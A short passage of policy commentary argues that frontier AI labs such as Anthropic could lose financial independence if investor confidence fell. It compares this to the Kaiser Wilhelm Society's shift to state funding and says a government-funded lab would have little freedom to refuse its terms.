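The labs could lose their financial independence without any decision in Washington. Anthropic has raised tens of billions of dollars from private investors. No government AI programme comes close to replacing that money, but the funding depends on investors' confidence. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society also began with mostly private funding, and turned to the state when inflation dried up its donations. If investors stopped paying for new data centres, the US government would be one of the few customers large enough to keep a frontier lab running, and the lab would have much less freedom to refuse its terms.
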